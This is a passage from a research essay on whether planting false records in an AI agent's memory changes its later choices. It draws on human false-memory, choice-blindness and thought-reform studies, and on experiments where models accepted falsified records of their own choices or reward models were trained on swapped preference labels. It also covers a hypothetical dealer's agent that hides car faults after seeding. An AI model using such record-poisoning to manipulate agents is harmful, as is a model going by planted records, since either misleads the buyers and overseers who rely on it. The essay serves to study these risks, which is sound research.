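The earlier figures were 94% for the unseeded copy and 71% for the seeded one, a difference of 23 points. If the seeded copy's rate were 85% after deletion, it would still be 9 points below the unseeded copy's, so 39% of the effect would remain.

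Deleting every later note that depends on the planted one would be more thorough, but the agent would need a record of those connections. Park and colleagues mention an early approach, truth maintenance systems, which record the reasons for each belief so that a program can revise its beliefs when a reason fails. Such a system would flag the rule about short answers once the March entry was deleted, but it might then keep the rule because the April sale really happened and supports it. The system would miss the link between the planted note and the sale, because the note caused the sale but was not a reason to believe it happened. To trace that link, the software would also have to record which notes the agent had read before each action.

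Restoring a backup from before the seeding avoids the problem, but it also erases everything genuine the agent has learned since. The experimenter still has to deal with the transcripts of past sessions, because a process like Anthropic's Dreams builds new notes from old transcripts. If one of those contains the gearbox story or the sale of the estate car, the next rewrite could put the lesson back.

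## Do false records of the past change later choices?

False records of the past can change later choices in both people and language models. In people, the changes are mostly small and narrow, such as eating less of one food, but false records of people's political answers have shifted their attitudes for at least a week. In models, the effect of a recorded past has ranged from almost nothing to about 15 percentage points. It is less clear whether these shifts change the model's values or only its understanding of the role it is playing.

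### An illness that never happened

Studies of false memories about food take two sessions. Participants first rate how sure they are that various things happened to them before age ten, and how much they like dozens of foods. A week later, each gets a profile that a computer supposedly worked out from these answers. One item is invented, such as getting sick after eating egg salad or loving asparagus on first trying it. Participants then fill in the questionnaires again.

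*The consequences of suggesting false childhood food events* (Bernstein, Scoboria and Arnold, 2015) pooled eight of these experiments, with 1,369 people. In the seven that allow the comparison, 40% of those who got a false suggestion came to believe the event had happened without remembering it, and another 7% said they remembered it. In the control groups, the rates were 8% and 2%. People who only believed the event had happened changed their liking for the food about as much as people who remembered it. Together, these two groups differed from everyone else by 0.58 standard deviations in how much they liked the food and by 0.40 in how willing they were to eat it.

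Those figures probably overstate the effect of the suggestion, because the studies did not randomly assign people to believe it. People who already disliked egg salad may more readily accept a story about getting sick on it, and some of the studies did not ask beforehand how much people liked the food. A fairer comparison is between everyone who got a suggestion and everyone who didn't. The published averages imply a difference between those groups of about 0.3 points on an eight-point scale, or 0.12 standard deviations.

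The pooled analysis also estimated how the effect came about. In standardised units, the link from suggestion to belief was 0.24 and the link from belief to liking was 0.26, which gives an indirect effect of

$$0.24 \times 0.26 \approx 0.06$$

The total effect of suggestion on liking was also 0.06, so on this analysis suggestion affected liking only through belief. The belief didn't have to be strong. People who believed without remembering rated the event at about 4 out of 8 on average, below the middle of the scale. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, a systematic review, suggests that ratings like these may show people disbelieving the event less rather than believing it happened.

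In *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences* (2008), Geraerts, Bernstein and colleagues told 120 students in the Netherlands that they had once got sick on egg salad, and gave 60 others a profile without that item. At the end of the session, a caterer brought in sandwiches with five fillings, supposedly as a thank-you, and the researchers measured what the students ate. Both the students who believed the story and those who rejected it ate less egg salad than the control group. Just thinking about getting sick on a food may put people off it for a while.

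Four months later, a different experimenter invited the students to a seemingly unrelated taste test, and 153 came. This time only the believers ate fewer egg-salad sandwiches than the control group (by 0.66 standard deviations), and they also ate fewer than the students who had rejected the story. The groups didn't differ in how much they ate of the other fillings on either occasion.

Other experiments used a story about spoiled peach yoghurt. In *Suggesting childhood food illness results in reduced eating behavior* (Scoboria, Mazzoni and Jarry, 2008), people who heard the story ate less yoghurt of every flavour but no fewer crackers. In *Personalized and not general suggestion produces false autobiographical memories and suggestion-consistent behavior* (Scoboria, Mazzoni and colleagues, 2012), people cut back only on peach yoghurt, and the reduction was as large after a month as after a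 week. A general suggestion that wasn't about the participant's own past had no effect. Those who reported a false memory cut back most, which doesn't fit easily with the pooled finding that remembering an event adds little to the effect of believing it happened.

Even the broadest of these effects was limited to one kind of food. A person can give up egg salad without giving up anything else they care about, so the food studies show that a false account of the past can change behaviour, but not that it can change values.

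Accepting a false food story also doesn't mean that someone is generally suggestible. In *"False Memory" is a linguistic convenience*, Bernstein, Scoboria and colleagues (2017) gave 360 students a food suggestion, a misinformation experiment and a set of word lists like the one that leaves out "sleep". A student's result on one of these did little to predict their results on the others. Similarly, an agent that resists one form of seeding may accept another.

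### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Choice blindness experiments change the record of a person's own judgement, which is closer to a value than a childhood illness is. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, introduced the method with a card trick:

1. The experimenter shows the participant photographs of two women's faces, and the participant points to the more attractive one.
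2. In three of the 15 rounds, a copy of the other face is hidden behind each photograph.
3. The experimenter lays the photographs face down and slides the hidden copy across, so the participant picks up the face they rejected.
4. The participant explains why they chose it.

The 120 participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even counting suspicions they reported afterwards. They missed swaps between dissimilar faces as often as swaps between similar ones. When they missed a swap, they explained the choice they hadn't made as confidently and in as much detail as their real choices. Some praised a feature that only the substituted face had, so they must have made up the reason on the spot, which psychologists call confabulation. Others gave reasons that fitted only the original face, such as a smile when the woman in the photo they were holding looked solemn.

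People may not care much which of two strangers' faces they prefer, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the trick on moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate moral statements on a clipboard from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). When a participant turned the page, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, revealing reversed versions underneath. A person who had given a 9 to forbidding mass surveillance of email now found a 9 beside a statement that the government should permit it.

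The experimenter had participants read these answers aloud and explain them. Participants corrected about half of the reversals, but 69% accepted at least one, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier. They were more likely to notice reversals of strong opinions, but still missed 31% of them when the original rating was a 1 or a 9.

People can fail to object to a false record of their opinion without having changed their minds. Some may have felt awkward about contradicting their own form, although the researchers tried to make corrections easy. A better test is to ask for their opinion again once the false record is out of sight.

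### Political attitudes a week later

In the first of two experiments in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018), 140 people gave their views on political issues, and the researchers secretly altered some of the answers. One group only had to confirm the altered answers, while the other also had to give arguments for them. Participants accepted about half of the altered answers as their own. When they rated the issues again later in the session and a week afterwards, their attitudes had moved towards the false answers. The shift was larger among people who had given arguments for those answers. A later thesis, *The malleability of political attitudes* (Strandberg, 2020), also identifies confabulated reasoning as an important part of how attitudes change.

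This is the closest human precedent for seeding an agent's values. The false record misstates the person's own verdict on a question of value, whereas in an implantation study it describes an event, from which people can draw their own lesson. The experimenter knows the original verdict, applies no open pressure, and later asks the same question again. Each step has a direct counterpart in an agent with a memory store.

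The proposed mechanism also seems to apply to AI agents. *Depolarizing American voters*, a study of false feedback about political surveys, proposes that people treat their survey answers as behaviour and infer their reasons from it. An agent reading its old notes has to do something similar, because it has no other way to know why it acted as it did.

The comparison has limits. People had their own opinions to compare with the altered form, which gave them a chance to catch about half of the false answers. An agent can't remember its earlier verdict, but its weights haven't changed, so it could answer the question again without looking at the record and compare the answers. It couldn't check a planted event this way. The human evidence also covers only what people said about their attitudes over a single week.

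It is less clear whether such shifts affect how people vote. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues altered survey answers during a Swedish election so that participants seemed to belong to the opposing political camp. Participants detected at most 22% of the changes, and their voting intentions shifted. But an Argentine study, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no change in voting intentions. Its participants were less confident about answers that had been altered without their noticing, so they may have kept some trace of their original view.

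The same manipulation also affects memory. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, 54 people watched a film of a kidnapping and answered questions about it. The researchers then altered some of their answers. When participants accepted an altered answer, their answer on a second questionnaire moved towards it 68% of the time. They changed only 19% of their unaltered answers.

### The forbidden key

People can also come to believe a false accusation about something they did minutes ago. Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel (1996), in *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*, had students type letters that another student, secretly working with the researchers, read aloud. The experimenter warned them not to press the ALT key because it would crash the computer. After a minute the computer crashed, though nobody had pressed the key, and the experimenter accused the typist of pressing it.

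Kassin and Kiechel measured three responses separately. They found that 69% of students signed a confession. To test whether students believed the confession, they had a stranger ask them what had happened as they left the room, and 28% said without reservation that they had hit the wrong key. When the experimenter asked students to reconstruct the event, 9% invented details.

The rates depended on how sure students could be of their own actions and on whether they faced false evidence. When the letters came fast and the reader claimed to have seen them press the key, every student signed the confession, 65% told the stranger they had done it, and 35% supplied details. When the letters came slowly and the reader made no such claim, 35% signed, but none came to believe they had done it.

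So a confession on its own is poor evidence of belief, and that includes the written confessions of prisoners in China and Korea. The students who typed fast had only a vague memory to check the witness's claim against, and an agent can check a claim about its past only against its records. If a false log entry records that the used-car dealer's agent deleted a customer's file, the agent's admission will show little except that it has read the log.

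### Do models notice a swapped choice?

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested for choice blindness in people and language models, using a task that developers rely on to train AI systems. The 50 human participants compared pairs of AI responses and picked the better one. In four of 20 rounds, the next page presented the response they had rejected as their choice, and they were asked to explain why they had chosen it. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps.

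But people who missed a swap didn't always adopt the false choice. Their explanation clearly fitted the false choice in 21% of all swaps, fitted their original choice in 34.5%, and was too vague to classify in 35.5%. AI raters made these classifications, with some manual checking. If they are right, the 91% figure measures how often people failed to object, and the share who adopted the false choice could be much smaller.

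Wu then gave fifteen models the same kind of task. Each model chose one of two responses and explained why. In the next message, Wu calmly congratulated the model on preferring the other response and asked what made it stronger. Nine models accepted the false choice in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six did so in 4 to 33%.

The nine models' success may be weak evidence of self-knowledge, since the original choice and the reasons for it were still in the context. In a further test, the context held only a label for the choice, without the reasons. Acceptance of false attributions rose reliably in four of the fifteen models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every false attribution, perhaps by rereading the two responses and judging them again.

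In a memory store, even the label may be missing or wrong. Condensing a page of reasoning to "preferred short answers" removes the reasoning that some models need to notice a change. If an experimenter then replaces that line with its opposite, nothing in the context contradicts it, so Wu's low acceptance rates are a poor guide to how agents would treat altered notes.

Open pressure changed models' choices far more often than a false statement about what they had chosen. In another condition, the message stated the model's choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. Among the thirteen models with clean data for this condition, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. Most of these models would correct a false statement about their choice but abandon the choice when someone disagreed with it. That looks like compliance, as when a student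 signs a confession without believing it. Newer models have replaced many of the fifteen, so the rates may be out of date.

A model is less likely to change its answer when it can see a record of it, at least when the question is hard. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to pick the right latitude for various cities. They then let it answer again, in most cases after giving it advice that supposedly came from another model. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when they hid its first answer and 13.1% of the time when they left it visible.

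They also falsified the record on an easy task, picking the even number out of two, by replacing the model's first answer with the wrong one. The model changed this false answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it was shown its real answer. It therefore wasn't just copying the answer attributed to it, though it kept about a quarter of the wrong answers on a task it could do perfectly. In some of those cases the advice also supported the wrong answer. Wu similarly found that models accepted a false choice more readily when their original preference had been weak. A false record probably has the most influence on close calls, which include many questions of value.

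False records can also change a model's weights if developers train on them. Reward models learn to score AI responses from records of which responses people chose. Wu trained reward models after swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of these records. With 10% of records swapped, the smaller of two models lost 0.9 percentage points of accuracy on held-out comparisons. With half swapped, choosing among several responses by that model's scores was no better than picking at random. Swapping the 30% of records that were the closest calls reversed 40% of that model's preferences, compared with 23% for the 30% that were clearest.

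### A good past and a bad one

Past conduct can affect a later moral choice in more than one direction. A person may keep acting as they have acted before, which psychologists call consistency. They may feel that a good deed has earned them some selfishness, which is moral licensing. Or they may try to make up for a bad deed, which is compensation. Research on people has found all three. For the dealer's agent, they would look like this:

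| Pattern | Planted record | Next letter about a faulty car |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It warned buyers about faults | It is more likely to mention the fault |
| Consistency | It kept faults quiet | It is less likely to mention the fault |
| Licensing | It warned buyers about faults | It is less likely to mention the fault |
| Compensation | It kept faults quiet | It is more likely to mention the fault |

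The patterns can cancel out when results are averaged across models. If a planted good record makes one model five points more candid and another five points less candid, the average effect is zero even though both models responded.

La Cava and Tagarelli looked for these patterns in models with 1 to 9 billion weights by giving a named character a good, neutral or bad past. In one prompt, they told the model that it was Alex and gave it a record of something Alex had done the week before, in this case the neutral act of "having an opinion". They then described a current decision in which a utility company had credited Alex with €30 by mistake, and Alex could return all of it, half or nothing. Alex's past had no bearing on the decision and was the only thing that varied between versions of the prompt.

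La Cava and Tagarelli recorded the probability that the model gave to each option instead of collecting answers. The table shows how the past changed the probability of the most moral option, in percentage points, averaged over 120 pairings of a past with a decision. The last column can differ from the other two by 0.1 because of rounding.

| Model | Good past instead of neutral | Bad past instead of neutral | Good past instead of bad |
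|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +9.7 | −5.6 | +15.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.2 | −2.2 | +5.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +3.3 | −1.9 | +5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.1 | −1.0 | +5.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +0.9 | −1.5 | +2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +3.8 | −0.5 | +4.3 |
| Ministral 8B | +1.8 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| OLMo 2 1B | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

The difference between the effects of a good and a bad past was statistically reliable in the first five models. The main pattern was that models with a record of good deeds went on to act consistently with it. Bad deeds had weak effects, and on this measure none of the eight models showed a reliable difference between a bad past and a neutral one. An experimenter who planted only records of misconduct could therefore conclude that records hardly affect a model's choices, even if good records would have changed them.

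La Cava and Tagarelli also tested prompts that each listed three past acts, of which zero to three were good and the rest neutral. In five models, the odds of the moral choice rose with every extra good act. Extra bad acts generally had a much smaller effect, and only Llama 3.2 3B became steadily less moral as their number grew. Qwen and Ministral became slightly more moral, which resembles compensation for the bad acts. Because the total was always three, the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of good acts from that of their share.

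A record can also change a model's internal state without changing its choice. By measuring the internal state of OLMo 2 7B, the researchers could tell a good past from a neutral one in 75% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%, yet the good past had no reliable effect on the model's choices. When they added the internal pattern for a good past to prompts with a neutral one, seven of the eight models shifted further towards the moral choice than they had after reading about a good deed, so the effect of the written record understated how far those models could shift.

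### A changed value, or a part to play?

A model that is told "You are Alex" and that Alex is generous may return the €30 because a generous character would. In that case, the choice reflects a cue about the role rather than a change in the model's preferences, just as an actor can play a thief one night and a saint the next without changing values.

Several of La Cava and Tagarelli's results fit this reading. Another character's deeds could shift the choice, and pleasant events with no moral content shifted it in three models. Good deeds had a reliably larger effect than such events in only two of the eight models. A general sense that the story is about nice people would explain much of this.

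In half of the models, the deeds had more effect when they were the character's own. A model that was only playing the character well would also keep track of whose past it was, so this doesn't show that these models had taken on the past as their own.

In people, a delay can distinguish the effect of a cue from a lasting change. On the day of the false suggestion, even students who rejected it avoided egg salad, but four months later only those who had believed it did. Political attitudes still differed a week after people last saw the false answers. A delay can't make this distinction in a seeded agent, because the planted note is back in its context every time it affects a choice, so in this respect its choices are always like the students' choices on the first day.

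A sceptic could reply that a cue repeated in every session might as well be a value, since a trained model's ordinary character is also a kind of role. The difference hardly matters to a buyer who never hears about the gearbox, but it does matter for predicting what the agent will do elsewhere. If the planted note has only made the dealer's agent think that its employer wants short answers, one sentence from the dealer asking it to be open about faults should undo the effect. If the agent now cares less about candour, it may obey that sentence and still leave out the next awkward fact that the sentence doesn't cover. None of the experiments on models described here tested which of these happens, which would require a design that distinguishes acceptance from belief.

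## What did thought reform do to prisoners in China and Korea?

Thought reform got most prisoners to comply in some way, but it changed the convictions of only a few. Most of those changes faded within months of release, though a handful lasted for years. These cases differ from the laboratory studies because the captors were trying to change people's values, controlled almost everything the prisoners read and heard, and eventually released many of them, so researchers could see what remained once the pressure ended.

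### How "brainwashing" became a research subject

The American journalist Edward Hunter introduced the word "brainwashing" to English readers in 1950. It translates *hsi nao*, "wash brain", a colloquial phrase Hunter quoted from Chinese informants (Lifton, 1961, *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*). People soon applied the word to almost anything Communists did. Lifton mentions an American visitor to Moscow who said the Russians were "brainwashing" expectant mothers to prepare them for natural childbirth.

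The Chinese authorities called their programme thought reform and aimed it mainly at the Chinese population. *Brainwashing* (Schein, 1960) links it to the Communist Party's early years, when the party was too weak to control peasants and captured soldiers by force and had to win them over. Westerners underwent thought reform in mainland China, where police arrested several hundred missionaries, students, doctors and businesspeople, and in North Korea, where the Chinese army ran a milder version in its prisoner-of-war camps.

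The Korean War made thought reform a research subject in the United States. Captured Americans signed peace petitions and made radio broadcasts for the enemy, and from 1952 some airmen confessed to waging germ warfare. Many Americans suspected a secret science of mind control, perhaps based on Ivan Pavlov's experiments with dogs. *Communist Interrogation and Indoctrination of "Enemies of the State"* (Hinkle and Wolff, 1956), a study by two New York physicians, instead traced the methods to police practices older than the Russian Revolution. It found that the police had refined these practices through use and that no scientist had designed them.

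Hinkle and Wolff examined released soldiers and civilians, some of them over several months. Lifton, a psychiatrist, interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese in Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955. Albert Biderman, a researcher for the US Air Force, drew on interviews with returned airmen. Edgar Schein, then an Army psychologist, helped to interview soldiers in 1953. *Coercive Persuasion* (Schein, Schneier and Barker, 1961) used interviews with 15 people three to five years after they had faced thought reform in Chinese prisons.

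### Wearing a prisoner down

Biderman (1957), in *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions from Air Force Prisoners of War*, separates two jobs that an interrogator had to do. The first was to make the prisoner compliant, and the second was to teach the prisoner what to comply with. Biderman sorted the techniques for the first job into eight groups:

| Method | Example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
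| Isolation | Solitary confinement | Removes other people's support and makes the prisoner depend on the interrogator |
| Control of perception | A bare cell, in darkness or bright light | Fixes attention on the prisoner's situation |
| Exhaustion | Too little food and sleep | Weakens the ability to resist |
| Threats | Death, or never going home | Creates anxiety and despair |
| Occasional favours | A reward for partly complying | Gives a reason to comply |
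| Shows of power | Acting as if cooperation is certain | Makes resistance look futile |
| Degradation | Filth, insults and no privacy | Makes resisting cost more self-respect than giving in |
| Trivial demands | Minute rules and forced writing | Builds a habit of obeying |

Biderman left physical torture out of his list of coercive methods because it was neither necessary nor especially effective. Attempts to extract a false confession were particularly likely to fail when interrogators used violence. However, Hinkle and Wolff report that stubborn resistance often provoked the violence, so the failures don't prove that violence made prisoners more resistant.

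Interrogators commonly used one painful method, making airmen stand or sit at attention for very long periods, in one case for a week with only brief breaks. Biderman thought this worked partly because the prisoner seemed to be causing his own pain. A man who kept standing also assumed that his captors would do something worse if he stopped, and they never had to show whether they would.

Farber, Harlow and West (1957) gave a psychological account of the same pressures in *Brainwashing, Conditioning, and DDD (Debility, Dependency, and Dread)*. Debility came from hunger, fatigue and disease. Dependency arose because only the captors could relieve the misery, and dread was a constant fear of death, pain or permanent captivity. According to Farber and colleagues, this state made small reliefs very rewarding, and the captors could then use them to reward whatever behaviour they wanted. The state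 didn't produce that behaviour by itself.

Suppose an exhausted prisoner gets a cigarette and a night's sleep after copying out a sentence about peace. The next day he gets nothing for the same act, and the day after that he gets a meal. In laboratory experiments on learning, such unpredictable rewards produce behaviour that persists even when the rewards stop. They also keep hope alive, which mattered because a prisoner who sank into complete apathy no longer responded to rewards and was useless to the captors. This account is an extrapolation from the laboratory, and nobody tested it on prisoners.

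### One prisoner's course

Schein divides the process of influence into three stages. In unfreezing, pressure undermines the prisoner's existing view of himself. In changing, he finds a new view that seems to solve his problems. In refreezing, the new view becomes stable. Hinkle and Wolff describe much the same process without using those names. Suppose the prisoner is a teacher in Peking who once wrote home about a trip through farming country.

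Police arrest the teacher without naming a crime and tell him that he knows what he did. After isolation and night-time questioning, he signs a first confession that he barely believes. Guards then move him into a cell with about eight Chinese prisoners who have gone further in their own reform. They all sleep so close together that they have to turn over on an agreed signal. He gets about two minutes at the latrine each morning, and he receives no letters. Lectures, group discussions and self-criticism fill the day until bedtime.

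When a prisoner says he is innocent, his cellmates surround him and shout at him for hours. Prisoners call this "the struggle". His cellmates notice if he repeats the right phrases without conviction, and they have names for such tricks, including "spreading a smoke screen". Many prisoners break down at about this point, weeping and no longer caring about their appearance.

The teacher starts to change when he sees that at least one cellmate sincerely wants to reform. He tries to understand that person's outlook and looks at his own past from what the cell calls "the people's standpoint". From that standpoint he is a spy, whatever he intended, because his letter described farms and such information could help an enemy of China. He confesses to spying, the authorities reject the confession, and he rewrites it perhaps half a dozen times. As it improves, his cellmates become friendly, and he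 has companions again after months of abuse.

The prisoner then studies Communist texts with the group, applies them to his daily conduct and may begin to teach other prisoners. This helps refreeze the new beliefs. Eventually a court sentences him to roughly the time he has already served and expels him from China. Once he leaves, he no longer has around him the cellmates who supported his new outlook. Schein argues that the outlook will last only if it fits the rest of the prisoner's personality and people who matter to him at home support it.

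*Coercive Persuasion* describes a prisoner whose turning point had little to do with facts. He feared that a confession of espionage would put him in an American mental hospital for life, so he rewrote it to look harmless to Americans and waited for the authorities to accept it. Two months later he offered to rewrite it again as a compromise. The judge responded with cold hostility, and his disgust upset the prisoner more than anything else. The prisoner came to feel that bargaining over the confession had been selfish, whether or not its contents were true, and he went on to re-examine his character more generally.

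Thought reform could change how people judged their past without changing what they remembered. Hinkle and Wolff found that even the "most brain-washed" had vivid memories of their imprisonment. None of those who confessed to espionage had been spies, but all had done something that counted as espionage under Chinese Communist law. Prisoners resisted much harder when interrogators demanded confessions to invented events, and they tended to retract such confessions. Some prisoners may still have formed false memories, since Hinkle and Wolff thought exhausted, isolated prisoners sometimes confabulated.

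Most memory seeding adds a false event to an agent's records. Seeding that more closely resembled thought reform would keep a true event and change the judgement attached to it. Suppose the used-car dealer's agent has a genuine note that it told a buyer about rust under the doors. An experimenter could add, "I did this to look honest, not to help her." The agent could confirm from its records that the event happened, but the records might not show whether the new judgement was fair. The experiments on agents described so far did not test this kind of change.

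### The closed world around the prisoner

Besides confession and re-education, Lifton describes eight themes that characterise the surroundings in which thought reform takes place:

1. Milieu control: the group controls what people hear and say, and tries to control what they say to themselves.
2. Mystical manipulation: leaders stage events so that they appear spontaneous and seem to serve a higher purpose.
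3. The demand for purity: everything is either good or evil, so everyone falls short and feels guilty.
4. The cult of confession: people must keep exposing their faults, including ones they don't have.
5. Sacred science: the doctrine is beyond question and also claims to be scientific.
6. Loading the language: stock phrases replace argument and bring thought to an end.
7. Doctrine over person: when someone's experience conflicts with the doctrine, the experience must be wrong.
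8. The dispensing of existence: the group decides who has a right to exist and who doesn't.

Several of the themes reinforce one another in the group cell. A prisoner who remembers writing an innocent letter has to reinterpret the letter in the group's vocabulary to fit the doctrine, and nobody in the cell will take his side.

The themes don't mention hunger or exhaustion. Langone points out in *Deception, Dependency, and Dread* that Lifton's work on Chinese universities showed that thought reform didn't require physical debilitation. Hinkle and Wolff describe a similar process in one-year schools for future Communist officials, where most students reached an emotional crisis, came through it by adopting the group's values, and often felt converted. But these schools also relied on overwork and fear. Students who did badly sometimes disappeared and were rumoured to have gone to prison. Lifton's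 Chinese subjects had left for Hong Kong, so his sample would have missed most of the people on whom thought reform had a lasting effect.

### How many prisoners gave in?

Estimates of how many American prisoners collaborated in the Korean camps depend heavily on what counts as collaboration. Schein reports estimates ranging from 10 to 70% for the share who committed at least one act of it. Julius Segal studied returned Army prisoners, and Farber and colleagues report that, by his criteria, 15% cooperated unduly with the enemy. Only 5% met the strictest standard, which required active resistance throughout captivity, and about 80% did neither.

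Most men in that large middle group were trying to survive. In the winter of 1950 to 1951, food, shelter and medicine were so scarce that more than 40% of the prisoners died within six months. The Chinese later improved conditions but kept the men isolated from one another by separating officers from the rest, planting informers and removing anyone who began to lead. Men who couldn't trust their friends had nobody to ask whether signing a petition was harmless or disloyal. Schein concludes that much of the collaboration was unwitting or showed poor foresight.

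The lectures were less effective. One lecturer told the men that very few Americans owned cars. Schein says there was virtually no ideological conversion among these prisoners and calls the indoctrination a dramatic failure.

Pressure on individuals produced more. Of 78 airmen whom interrogators in North Korea pressed to confess to germ warfare, 38 confessed and 40 did not, according to Hinkle and Wolff. Even this count makes the two groups look more distinct than they were. Biderman arranged the airmen's possible responses on a scale:

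| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Complete resistance | Refuses to discuss the accusation |
| Defensive resistance | Argues that he is innocent |
| Defensive compliance | Writes a confession but refuses to sign it, or fills it with obvious contradictions |
| Active compliance | Does everything asked and pretends to repent |
| Complete compliance | Believes in his guilt and sides with his captors |

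None of the men reached the last level, and none stayed at the first when the pressure was long and intense. So one could truthfully say that they all resisted or that they all complied.

The captors wanted each man to describe invented crimes in detail, treat them as part of a larger conspiracy, and thank his captors for his new political convictions. Interrogators made this harder by seldom saying plainly what they wanted. Prisoners had to guess, and some failed to comply only because they couldn't work it out. North Korean interrogators who demanded specific false statements got them faster. It was therefore much easier to get a false confession from a prisoner than to get him to behave like a convert.

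It was hard to predict who would give in. Hinkle and Wolff report that resistance didn't correlate with rank, education, religion or length of service. Lifton noticed that many of the soldiers who had resisted most aggressively had significant antisocial tendencies. Farber and colleagues suggest this is because ordinary social training teaches people to keep talking and to respond to others, even enemies.

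After the armistice, 21 American prisoners refused to go home, while more than 4,000 returned. Hinkle and Wolff found little sign that even these 21, who look like the clearest converts, cared about Communism. Most had a reputation among their fellow prisoners as informers and expected to be charged in the United States. The Chinese had also promised them education and a better living. Some found life in China disappointing and later went back to America.

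In a 1956 pamphlet on Communist interrogation, the US Army concluded that nobody had definitively documented a case of brainwashing among American prisoners of war in Korea. Many of those prisoners had collaborated, but the Army was looking for changed beliefs. The few lasting converts came from civilian prisons in mainland China.

### What remained after release?

Schein estimates that perhaps no more than 50 Westerners went through the full process in a group cell. The other civilians met inefficient prisons, or staff who didn't think them important enough to reform. *Coercive Persuasion* sorts the results into types:

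| Outcome in prison | Typical course after release |
|---|---|
| No visible influence and no confession | More hostile to Communism |
| Little compliance, at a psychological cost | Tense, restless or emotionally numb for a time |
| A confession the prisoner considered basically true and harmless | Little guilt about it, and more hostility to the regime |
| A confession the prisoner knew to be false | Ashamed, and either silent about it or constantly explaining it |
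| Sincere new attitudes that clashed with old ones | Praised the captors in stock phrases, then gave the new attitudes up within a year |
| Sincere new attitudes that fitted the rest of the personality, at least partly | Kept using the new standards |

The fifth type fits the public's picture of brainwashing. These people crossed into Hong Kong praising their captors and describing their own crimes. After a few weeks or months at home, they recognised that they had complied against their will. During this period, which Hinkle and Wolff call "reality testing", they talked to friends, read back issues of newspapers and magazines, and compared what they learned with what they had heard in prison.

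People of the last type still held changed values after their release. They worried that buying a few prints or thinking about a house was self-indulgent. They cared more about the poor and less about money and success, and some dropped old friends who now seemed selfish. Some never stopped moving between gratitude for their imprisonment and horror at it. Lifton also found a lasting convert, a priest he calls Father Simon, "the converted Jesuit".

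The prison aimed for obedience and commitment to the Chinese Communist Party, but even the most influenced people in *Coercive Persuasion* hadn't transferred their loyalty to the Party. They had adopted ethical ideals that Communism shared with other traditions, such as unselfishness, and had moved somewhat to the left politically. Seeding an agent's memory could likewise cause a lasting change in its values that differs from the intended one, and a test for only the intended change would miss it.

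Many of the converts had leaned towards Communism before their arrest. Hinkle and Wolff studied people whom others had described as successfully brainwashed. These people had rebelled against their parents, had few ties at home, spoke fluent Chinese and sympathised with the oppressed. Most had already found socialist ideas attractive. They had turned down a chance to leave China because they wanted to see how the revolution would work out. Prison seems to have turned their intellectual sympathy into a temporary commitment. Much the same may be true of German soldiers in Soviet camps during the Second World War. About 10% of them developed some sympathy for Communism, but Germany had had a large Communist party before Hitler.

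### How far can the interviews be trusted?

Without a control group, researchers couldn't separate the effects of captivity from those of persuasion. They didn't know what the prisoners would have believed after three years in an ordinary prison, or after three years of studying Communism while free.

Schein notes that almost all the successful reforms came from the Peking prison, which had more skilled and motivated staff than the other prisons. Skilled persuasion may explain this, but so may the prisoners' backgrounds. Some of the Americans arrested in Peking had come as students, and students may have been more open to the new China than, say, a missionary in a provincial town. With so few cases, the two explanations are hard to separate.

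The prisoners had reasons to shape their accounts. A soldier who might face charges for collaboration had good reason to emphasise coercion, and a civilian might have wanted to explain away an embarrassing confession. The samples were also unrepresentative. *Coercive Persuasion* sought people who had faced the full force of thought reform, so its 15 cases can show which kinds of outcome are possible but not how common each one is. The book presents its conclusions about who was easiest to influence as hypotheses.

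Military and intelligence agencies also had an interest in what the research found. Hinkle and Wolff were consultants to the Defense Department, the Air Force employed Biderman and supported the work of Farber and colleagues, and Schein had been in the Army. *Coercive Persuasion* thanks a member of the Society for the Investigation of Human Ecology, which the CIA secretly funded while also sponsoring drug experiments. Officials had reasons to welcome opposite findings, since evidence of a dangerous new weapon could justify research money, while evidence of loyal soldiers could reassure the public. According to Time's *Collaboration in Korea*, Biderman argued in a later book that some military officials had exaggerated collaboration because they wanted stricter discipline.

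Despite these problems, two findings seem fairly secure. The first is that no technique was irresistible, which researchers reported even though they had a motive to find one. The second is that lasting converts were rare. It would be hard to attribute this to prisoners hiding their conversion, since several converts defended their captors in public even though doing so did them some harm. It is much less certain why those few changed.

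### What the captors couldn't reach

The captors controlled almost everything around a prisoner, which let them control much of what he said and did. It also distorted some factual beliefs, even among sceptics, because prisoners had nobody to correct what they heard. Hinkle and Wolff thought that every prisoner held this way for years came to have some distorted beliefs. Prisoners' values were affected much less, partly because the captors had no control over their past.

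According to *Coercive Persuasion*, someone who had seen the Communists commit a single act of brutality before arrest could be almost immune to persuasion in prison. Seeing them do something absurd could have a similar effect. Soldiers arrested one medical missionary as a spy because they mistook some staplers for telegraph keys. The missionary decided the Communists were hopeless, and nothing in prison changed that opinion.

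Persuasion also required the prisoner to understand what was being said. One man learned Chinese in prison, and the pressure became much worse once he understood his cellmates. Others "forgot" their Chinese to protect themselves. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that words added to the effect of hunger, cold and confinement, which prisoners felt whether or not they understood Chinese.

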